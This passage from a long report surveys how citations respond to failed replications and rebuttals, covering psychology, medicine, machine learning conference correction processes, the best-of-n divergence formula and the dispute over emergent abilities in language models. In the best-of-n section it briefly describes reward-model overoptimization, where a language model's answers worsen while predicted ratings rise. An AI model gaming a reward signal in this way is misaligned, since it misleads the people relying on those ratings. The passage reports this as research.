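The psychology project's format may partly explain why studies that failed to replicate kept being cited. It reported 100 replications in a single article and emphasized the overall result, so a researcher could easily have heard of the project without learning that a particular study had failed. The original authors had less excuse, since they presumably knew whether their own studies had replicated. But *Revised* (2019), an online analysis of the same project, found no significant difference in how often authors cited their own replicated and unreplicated studies.

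Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, studied cases where the correction was much harder to miss. Large teams of laboratories had tested four psychological effects in samples 23 to 211 times the size of the originals and found essentially nothing. Two of the effects were famous. One was ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it. The other was facial feedback, the idea that people's expressions influence their feelings, so that making them smile makes them find cartoons funnier.

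Hardwicke and colleagues classed a citation as favourable if the citing author used it to support the effect. They compared citations from the year before each replication with those from later years, up to 2019.

| | Ego depletion (1998 paper) | Facial feedback (1988 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in 2015 and in 2019 | 191 and 199 | 56 and 41 |
| Favourable before the replication | 79% | 88% |
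| Favourable afterwards | 77% | 78% |
| Also cited the replication in 2017 | 20% | 13% |
| Also cited the replication in 2019 | 18% | 41% |

The replicators reached about the same verdict on both papers, but later authors treated the two differently. By 2019, two in five articles citing the facial feedback paper also cited the replication, and the paper had lost about a quarter of its yearly citations. The ego depletion paper was almost unaffected. Its replication had used a computer task adapted from a later study, so defenders of the original experiment had an obvious reply. More than 88% of the articles citing that later study also cited the replication.

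Some authors who continued to support an effect had considered the evidence against it. Across all the cases, 60 articles cited both the original study and the replication and still favoured the original, and 31 of them defended that choice. Among these and the other articles that offered a defence, the most common argument was that the replication had used a different method or different conditions. Others pointed to other supporting evidence, and two questioned the replicators' competence. Few of the defenders were the original authors or their past collaborators. Ego depletion and facial feedback are therefore contested claims, but most of the favourable citations came from articles that didn't mention the replication.

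Medicine has similar cases. Hardwicke and colleagues cite work by Tatsioni and colleagues (2007) on observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happen to have made different choices. Researchers kept citing these studies favourably after randomized trials strongly contradicted their claims. Hardwicke and colleagues also describe Greenberg's 2009 study of the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Researchers heavily cited the theory that a protein called beta amyloid plays a part in the disease and ignored several studies that contradicted it.

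### Do steady citations mean that nobody learned?

Continued citation alone doesn't show that scientists ignore rebuttals, because authors often cite a paper for reasons other than believing its disputed claim. Worm's paper kept its citations even though the people who knew most about its 2048 projection stopped mentioning the projection. This explanation doesn't work for ego depletion, because Hardwicke and colleagues counted a citation as favourable only if it supported the effect itself, and more than three-quarters of citations still did.

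Critics replacing believers can explain only a little of why citations hold steady, because there are too few critics. Critical citations made up 5% of the total in the fisheries study, and unfavourable ones never exceeded 7% for ego depletion. Excluding such citations does make the fall somewhat larger than in the raw counts. Suppose that a paper would have received 100 citations without a failed replication. If it loses 14%, as in Clark and colleagues' study, and 12% of the remaining 86 acknowledge the failure, as in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's, about 76 citations don't mention it, a fall of roughly a quarter. This is only a rough estimate because it combines two different samples.

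A paper's citation count can also hold steady while the people citing it change. A researcher commenting at The Scholarly Kitchen said that people in his field stop citing a discredited paper and have no reason to cite its rebuttal either. If the dispute also draws new readers who cite the paper, the total may hardly change. Coupé and Reed's finding that replicated papers gain citations makes this plausible. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test it directly without knowing who read the letters, but they think it is unlikely because citations to the criticised papers followed such steady trends.

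McDiarmid and colleagues (2021), whose work Hardwicke and colleagues discuss, showed psychologists the results of replications and found that the psychologists often revised their beliefs about the original effects, though only modestly. This suggests that psychologists can accept a correction once they see it, although people may be more open-minded when they know someone is studying their reactions.

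Before the replications, researchers in the fields that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied bet on which findings would hold up, and their predictions were good. The papers they considered less likely to replicate also had more citations. The people betting may not have been the ones citing the papers, but a high citation count clearly did not mean that specialists trusted a result. A failed replication may be news mainly to authors outside the specialty. Judging by the critical letters, those authors are also the least likely to come across it.

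## Machine learning: few ways to correct a paper, few measurements

A critic of a paper in *Nature* or *PNAS* can send the journal a letter. The main machine learning conferences have no equivalent, so corrections usually appear as preprints, blog posts or threads on social media. There seems to be no systematic study of how machine learning authors cite papers after a rebuttal. In related work, researchers have measured whether reproducible papers get more citations and how many errors published papers contain. The rest of the evidence comes from individual cases.

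### What can happen to a flawed paper

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that most machine learning conferences have no standard way to attach an erratum to a paper and let its authors decide whether to correct it. Authors can correct or withdraw the version on arXiv, but this doesn't change the copy in the conference proceedings.

The NeurIPS main track handbook (2026) allows authors to make minor changes for a short time after the conference. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication status if the authors broke its code of ethics or if none of them came to present it. Neither reason concerns whether the results are correct. A separate policy, *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (NeurIPS, 2024), covers misconduct such as falsifying results or colluding with reviewers. The penalties it lists apply to people and include suspensions and reports to employers.

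Conferences can be unsure how to handle even faults that are easy to check. An outside analysis found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with references to works that don't exist, a typical mistake of language models. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reported that NeurIPS and ICLR both treat such references as grounds for rejection or retraction. But the NeurIPS board responded that the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, the statistics blogger Jessica took this to mean the board was unsure what to do about the papers.

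Some other venues have a correction process. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, accepts revisions and errata and publishes a summary of each revision, according to its page *Requesting Corrections*. But the complete volumes keep the original text, and search engines may not pick up the change. The Educational Data Mining conference has a curator who answers authors' requests within four weeks, puts errata next to the original paper and can issue retractions, according to EDM's *Proceedings Curator*. PMLR (2023), the series that publishes ICML's papers, invited readers of one volume to propose fixes through GitHub. The ACL and EDM procedures mainly help authors who want to correct their own work, and are less useful to a critic whom the authors ignore.

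Critics can comment publicly on ICLR submissions through the reviewing site OpenReview, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see these comments and that they have little influence. Some corrections appear only on social media. Keller Jordan found that the paper introducing Sophia, an algorithm for training language models, had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard algorithm. He posted this on Twitter but never published a paper about it because he thought the field wouldn't value one.

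Failed reproductions have a better outlet. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018, and since 2023 its papers have appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which gives reproducibility studies a special certification. In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track. NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, welcomed careful failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations. However, TMLR must first accept the study, and it does not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The track also takes only studies of work published since 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, so a new study of Doc2Vec, which dates from 2014, would not be eligible.

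### Do reproducible papers get more citations?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found that social science papers that fail to replicate are cited more than those that succeed. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed their data and disagreed. He objected to their use of a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean, because in these data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. He also objected to pooling psychology, economics and general social science. If papers from a heavily cited field fail more often, pooling makes it look as if failing to replicate leads to more citations.

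When Raff pooled the fields himself, Google Scholar's counts showed no relationship between replication and citations, while Semantic Scholar's showed more citations for papers that had replicated. But he could not work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at their 80 papers, and used all 139 records in their files. Some of his disagreement with them may therefore come from the choice of papers.

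Raff's own model follows each paper's citations year by year for up to ten years. Leaving out some details, the expected number of citations for a paper in year *t* is

μ<sub>*t*</sub> = μ × *b*<sup>max(*t* − *s*, 0)</sup>

where μ is the paper's starting rate, *b* is the factor by which the rate changes each year, and *s* is the delay before it starts to change. A paper that starts at 5 citations a year, with a growth factor of 1.2 and a delay of two years, gets 5 in the second year, 6 in the third and 7.2 in the fourth. The starting rate depends on the field and on whether the paper replicated:

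log μ = *a*<sub>field</sub> + β<sub>field</sub> × (1 if replicated, 0 if not)

If a field's β were 0.3, its papers that replicated would get about 1.35 times as many citations as those that didn't. Raff estimated a separate β for each field and replaced the Poisson model with one that allows the variance to exceed the mean.

He found no relationship between reproducibility and citations in psychology, economics or social science, and a positive one in medicine, which he had added from another project. For machine learning, he used papers that he had previously tried to reproduce from their text, without the authors' code. He had failed to reproduce 36% of them, nearly 100 papers. The papers he had reproduced received more citations, as did papers that came with code and papers with more references per page.

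This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that machine learning authors respond to corrections. Raff initially withheld the papers' titles, so citing authors could hardly have reacted to his results. He worried that readers would take "not reproduced by this author" to mean "not reproducible" and that junior researchers would suffer for it. More likely, a clearly written paper is easier both to reproduce and to build on. Raff also chose many of the papers out of personal interest, and one person's failure to reproduce a method is weaker evidence against it than failures by several laboratories.

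### Counting errors with GPT-5

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 published papers chosen at random from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR. It covered only errors with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. GPT-5 first listed possible errors. A second pass removed false alarms and marked as "potentially substantive" any error that might change a result or mislead a typical reader.

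| | Papers | Errors per paper, earliest year | Errors per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

The system reported an average of 4.66 errors per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The researchers examined all 316 errors reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. These figures give a rough estimate of 6.5 real errors per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). The estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and because the 60 papers all had at least one error marked as potentially substantive.

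The number of errors rose over time even when Bianchi and colleagues gave the system only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. Longer appendices, which give authors more room for mistakes, therefore don't seem to explain all of the rise. More mathematics in those ten pages could account for some of the increase, since more than half of all the errors were in mathematics, but Bianchi and colleagues didn't test whether the pages had become more mathematical.

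Most of the errors were minor, but a few were serious. In an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. A human checker constructed a counterexample to a theorem in an ICLR 2021 paper on graph neural networks. Bianchi and colleagues identify these papers only by conference and topic. Like Raff, they measured how common the problem is without publicly correcting particular papers, so someone who cites the false theorem will have no easy way to know it is false. They also didn't look at how later authors used the mistaken results.

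### Four corrections and where they appeared

For years, the evidence against Doc2Vec's accuracy figure was scattered across the internet. Mesnil and colleagues had challenged the figure in their paper on film reviews. Other evidence included a StackExchange question from 2014, an answer there from 2015 and a post to a discussion group about word2vec, Mikolov's earlier method for representing single words. Raff and Farris brought the problem to wider attention in 2022. By then, a researcher who had read only the Doc2Vec paper was unlikely to come across the dispute.

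Raff and Farris suggest that releasing code can delay corrections of this kind. Their main example is word2vec, whose code carries out different steps from those described in the paper. Thousands of people used the code, but nobody publicly documented the difference for six years. If Mikolov had released no code, they argue, other researchers would have had to rebuild the method from the paper, and their failures would have forced a correction. Raff and Farris concede that they don't know how to test this. Their argument fits with Raff's finding that papers with code get more citations, since working code can make a method popular even if the paper describes it wrongly.

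The best-of-*n* formula from OpenAI's summarization paper spread differently, because later authors used it in their calculations. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), Coste and colleagues (2024) and others studied the effects of optimizing a language model against a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings. With enough optimization, the answers get worse even as their predicted ratings rise. These researchers used the formula as a simple measure of how much optimization they had applied.

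The error comes from an assumption that the model never gives the same answer twice. Let *u* be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* answers, its density is *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so the divergence is

∫₀¹ *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> log(*nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) d*u* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

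If the *n* draws can include duplicates, selection changes the output less, and the formula gives too high a value. Simple cases show how large the error can be. In each, the model chooses among equally likely answers with different scores.

| Possible answers | *n* | True divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.30 | 3.62 |

The formula is nearly exact when the model has many more possible answers than *n*, and badly wrong when it has fewer. Models rarely repeat a long answer word for word, so the error may affect the reward-model studies only slightly. But Schaeffer and colleagues call the bound loose, and the size of the effect remains a guess until someone redoes the calculations. Citing passages also need careful reading, because a sentence such as "we compute the divergence as in Stiennon and colleagues" looks like a routine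 citation of a method but relies on the refuted equality.

Sometimes a rebuttal does appear in a peer-reviewed venue and hardly anyone cites it. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as photographs, with tiny changes that cause a model to misclassify them. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that these examples work because models rely on real patterns in the data that people can't see. Nakkiran replied the same year in the online journal *Distill* with "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too". He constructed adversarial examples that did not depend on such patterns and were defects of the model.

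According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Nakkiran's reply has 2% as many citations as the original. At most 2% of the papers that cite Ilyas and colleagues can therefore also cite the reply, compared with about 10% for critical letters in the general science journals that Chen and colleagues studied. More authors may know of the reply than this figure suggests, because *Distill* published it as part of a longer discussion of the paper, and some may cite the whole discussion. The word "Too" in Nakkiran's title suggests that some adversarial examples are features and others are bugs. If so, the reply limits the original claim without refuting it, and an author who cites only the original is not necessarily repeating a mistake.

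The rebuttals to model collapse also limit a claim, by rejecting its assumption that each new model trains only on data from the previous one. Under that assumption, in the simplest mathematical version, linear regression, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If each model instead trains on all the data so far, the newest batch is 1/*i* of the total at generation *i*, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/*i*². The tenth model then has 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55 times the error of the first, and no later model exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that error.

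The dispute over which case is more realistic has continued, so the prediction that future models will collapse is contested but not refuted. A later paper, "Strong Model Collapse", argued that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Rylan Schaeffer complained in a public comment on OpenReview that the paper left out contrary evidence. By his account, the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected it but was overruled, and ICLR 2025 gave it a Spotlight, a mark of distinction.

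### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing guidelines and the same prestige as the main track. They chose the name because a paper's results can be reproducible while its conclusions are misleading, as they believe happened with model collapse. A submission would have to be rigorous and constructive, and challenge something important in an influential paper. Criticism of minor details or of who deserves credit would not qualify. The criticised researchers would take part in the review, and the conference would link each accepted critique to its target, as journals do with errata. Their sample submission critiques an ICLR 2025 paper on min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word.

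Schaeffer and colleagues point to a precedent at NeurIPS, which created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, partly because researchers had too little incentive to publish that kind of work. One of the three objections they discuss is that good critiques already get into the main conferences. For example, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. NeurIPS published the critique and gave it an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that it came up to six years after the papers it criticised, and that most critics have a harder time. Reviewers may not care about the paper being criticised, or may have ties to it. Andreas Kirsch met with indifference even at TMLR, which explicitly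 invites reproducibility studies, and had to push back hard before it accepted his. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have compared acceptance rates for critiques and other papers.

Another worry is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, perhaps even organized campaigns against well-known researchers. Schaeffer and colleagues propose enforcing the guidelines strictly and letting the original authors respond. Refutations can also be wrong, as the first version of the critique of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was. The group accepts this risk and suggests several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers. Some of them wrote the rebuttals they use as examples, so they have a personal interest in the track. They acknowledge that most of their anecdotes probably have another side.

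Prestige may not be enough, because in other sciences even critical letters in *Nature* and *Science* had no detectable effect on citations of the papers they criticized. Linking each critique to its target may help more, because authors would no longer need to search for the critique. But the link would only help authors who visit the conference's page.

NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal as a position paper in 2025 but did not adopt it for 2026. It lists a 2026 call for reproducibility papers and none for refutations. The reproducibility track is the closest substitute, and would suit someone who reran an experiment from 2025 and got a different result. It would be an awkward place for a critic who had found a gap in a proof, since there would be no experiment to reproduce.

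## Emergent abilities: the claim, the rebuttal and the citations since

One of the best-known critiques to reach the main programme of a leading conference, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, disputes the claim that language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow. The claim matters for AI safety because a model that gains skills without warning might gain dangerous ones. Defenders of the claim have since responded with new experiments. Some versions of it are now refuted, and others are still contested.

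### The claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating from the performance of smaller models cannot predict such an ability. On a graph of performance against model size, performance stays near chance up to a certain size and then rises well above chance.

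"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" took its examples from earlier work. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. Another example was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that a different design might be needed. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

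Wei and colleagues cautioned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data or training can produce it in a smaller model. They also raised the objection that later became the rebuttal, that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can hide gradual progress. To check this, they measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. This loss falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer, and it improved even among small models that scored near chance. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation at best, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

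The paper had more than 5,500 citations four years after it appeared, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences.

### How gradual progress can look like a jump

In their rebuttal, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the objection about scoring into a mathematical model. Rylan Schaeffer later led the proposal for a refutations track.

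They start from the observation that a model's loss per token usually falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, for example as

loss = (*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability *p* that the model gets a given token right is then e<sup>−loss</sup>, which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer has *L* tokens and that the model gets each one right or wrong independently. Two ways of scoring the answer give

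exact match = *p*<sup>*L*</sup>

expected wrong tokens = *L*(1 − *p*)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores look very different:

| Chance of getting each token right | Answers exactly right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Between the first row and the second, the model eliminates three of its five errors, but its exact-match score rises by only 11 percentage points. The score then rises by 49 points between the second row and the last, as the model eliminates another one and a half errors. Someone who saw only the middle column would think the ability had appeared from almost nothing. The effect is stronger for longer answers and disappears for one-token answers, where exact match is *p*.

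A small test set exaggerates the jump. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, in which case it seems to lack the ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but found that the model still reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

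Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because the model only has to pick one option, and its score depends on which option it gives the highest probability. If there are two options and the probability of the right one rises from 49% to 51%, the score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, only improves from 0.26 to 0.24. This explanation is weaker than the one for long answers because a benchmark averages over many questions, so its score jumps only if many of them cross the halfway point at about the same model size.

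### Three tests of the rebuttal

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly instead. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

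Next the researchers looked at published results from BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric, but at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had annotated by hand. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric, since the most common metrics would account for most of the jumps anyway. A direct comparison provides more convincing evidence, because LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score.

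"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that among so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few would probably show a jump by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000.

For the third test, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly in the larger networks. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly.

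The vision experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### The case for the defence

The year after the original paper, Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit seems arbitrary and does little to show whether the model can add. Wei agreed that a smoother metric would be very useful if it could predict when larger models will start to get exact answers, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

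With this argument, Wei accepts the experimental results and defends a different claim, that useful performance can arrive suddenly even if the model improves gradually. He also challenged the rebuttal directly, pointing out that even the cross-entropy loss has a sharp bend on the task of converting words from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists this task with modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and French–English translation as cases where performance jumps under partial-credit metrics.

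However, some partial-credit metrics are not fair tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, two common scores for generated text, can also fall sharply when the error rate rises slightly. The bend in the loss is therefore better evidence than a jump in one of these scores.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues proposed comparing models by pre-training loss (their average error in predicting the training text) instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical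 word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right option began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score started improving earlier, which seems to support the rebuttal, but they argued that this was not real progress, because a model can improve its score merely by becoming less confident. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better. A model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 without knowing any answers. The models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

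Du and colleagues present their result as proof that emergent abilities exist, but it supports a narrower claim than the one from 2022. Their definition replaces size with loss, so a smaller model that trains for longer can cross the threshold too. Performance also rose gradually past the threshold rather than jumping. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. They tried continuous metrics only on multiple-choice exams, where a model may improve suddenly because it has learned the required answer format.

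In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides have neglected chance. Researchers usually train only one or a few models of each size. For each size, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models that differed only in their random seeds, which determine a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

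At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The proportion of successful models generally rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model per size might therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which cluster each model fell into.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer. That metric is strict, so their second experiment is more informative. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and retrained each version on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored close to 0% because they couldn't follow the multiple-choice format, while others reached at least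 the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on the exam questions also formed more than one cluster (p < 0.001).

These results suggest that jumps in individual models can be real even though the probability of a jump changes gradually. But the models were small, and in the Qwen experiment they were partly just learning suddenly how to answer in the right format. Training hundreds of copies of a large model would cost too much.

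*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found that abilities arrive abruptly and at random times, and that larger models acquire them earlier and in more runs. Copying a trained model's attention patterns, which control which earlier words it draws on, into an earlier version of the same model could make the ability appear there. However, these experiments examined changes during one model's training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes.

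### Which versions are refuted

The refuted version of the claim is that GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic reflect a sudden change in the models. The jumps disappear when the same answers are scored differently, and the smaller models have some of the ability. Wei replied without disputing either result. A sharp rise in exact-match accuracy on any task is therefore not enough to show that a model changed suddenly.

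Two broader versions of the claim are contested. The first is that some abilities appear abruptly even under continuous metrics, and Du et al. and Zhao et al. present new evidence for this. The second is that nobody can predict these abilities from smaller models. When an author writes that "large language models have emergent abilities", readers often can't tell which version the author means.

### How authors cite the claim

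Twelve passages from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how authors now write about emergent abilities, but they can't be used to estimate how common each view is. They come from five searches of arXiv and a few other leads. Three of the searches named the dispute over metrics, which favours authors who know about it. All twelve passages discuss the claim itself, and the searches would tend to miss papers that cite Wei and colleagues for something else, such as their catalogue of prompting methods.

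Three of the passages repeat the claim without mentioning the dispute:

- Yang (2026), in *LLM2IR*, a master's thesis on document search, restates the 2022 definition. It calls the existence of emergent abilities a strong reason to use large models for search, while conceding that they "seem not directly relevant". The thesis's experiments don't depend on the claim.
- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how accuracy on modular arithmetic suddenly begins to rise once training exceeds 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations. This may be a sound example, since it is one of the tasks that reportedly jump under partial credit too.
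- *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) says that the specific abilities of AI models remain highly unpredictable, and compares their sudden appearance to water freezing. The claim matters more here than in Yang's thesis because the paper is about how to govern AI.

Classifying a paper from a single passage can lead to mistakes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) says in its abstract, without criticism, that Wei and colleagues demonstrated abrupt transitions. But it later devotes a subsection to the rebuttal and describes it as foundational for the study. That subsection summarizes the rebuttal inaccurately. It says that Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results using metrics such as cross-entropy and found mostly smooth improvement across model families. They actually rescored the outputs of two families,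 using token edit distance for one and the Brier score for the other.

The other eight passages acknowledge the dispute. Two are in works that newcomers are likely to read, where they will find the claim and the rebuttal together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, presents the claim and then the rebuttal.

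*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) contrasts the rebuttal with a 2022 warning by Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly. It says that "some apparent emergences" disappear under continuous metrics, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues found. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents Du and colleagues' threshold as a reply to the rebuttal.

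The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tells policymakers that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably, but that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. Its example is adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. The rebuttal by Schaeffer and colleagues is strongest for similar arithmetic, but they didn't test step-by-step prompting. The example is also as much about a new way of using models as about an increase in their size, so it doesn't illustrate either side's argument well.

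The remaining three passages, from Zhao and colleagues, a theoretical paper and Google DeepMind, are more useful as examples of how people interpret the rebuttal.

### Citing the rebuttal for more than it proves

In 2023 a physicist wrote a blog post about the "phase transition" in language models, which he found fascinating. In *Emergence? in large language models (revised edition)* (2024), he admitted, "I did not do my homework." The rebuttal had come out before his first post. The revised post quotes the rebuttal's abstract at length but doesn't mention Wei's reply or the rebuttal's own statement that language models may still have emergent abilities. He also says that the original paper won a best-paper award at a conference, although the paper appeared in a journal, TMLR.

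*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) makes a milder version of the same mistake by describing emergence as largely a product of metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this only for particular tasks and models, and wrote that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly.

Zhao and colleagues misread the rebuttal in the other direction. They cite it as showing that 8% of the BIG-Bench tasks with the sharpest jumps remain emergent after accounting for the choice of metric. The figure seems to be the remainder after subtracting the 92% of jumps that appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. The remaining jumps appeared under different metrics, which can also create jumps, and nobody had shown that they persist under a continuous metric.

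A more serious mistake would be to cite the rebuttal as proof that developers will be able to predict new capabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models. A forecaster has to choose a smooth metric in advance, predict its value for an untrained model, and work out what that value means for the task people care about. A small error in the predicted value can lead to a large error in the last step. If an answer has 100 tokens, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.98 will produce a perfect answer 13% of the time. At 0.99 this rises to 37%, and at 0.999 to 90%.

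The safety plan in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. The paper warns that focusing on smooth metrics, as the rebuttal does, may be hindsight bias, because researchers identify the right metric only after they have seen the jump. The rebuttal may therefore support this assumption less than it seems to. The paper also points out that capabilities can jump without a new training run. If someone outside the company discovers a better way to use an already public model, many people could suddenly gain abilities that never went through safety testing.

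*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tried to predict when an ability would appear during training, and included runs in which the ability could never appear to count false alarms. One early warning sign gave no false alarms in ten such runs with simple languages, but gave false alarms in all ten with a language designed to make that sign unreliable. A combination of signs based on how the ability works avoided false alarms in both settings.

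## Interpretability claims that failed later tests

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs, often by examining the numbers inside it. In the dispute over emergent abilities, both sides could check whether a model's arithmetic was correct, but interpretability researchers rarely have a correct explanation to compare theirs with. An explanation can therefore look convincing for years before someone devises a test that it could fail. Several of the best-known tests apply an interpretability method to a model that has learned nothing. If the resulting explanations look as good as those for the trained model, the original explanations probably didn't describe what it had learned.

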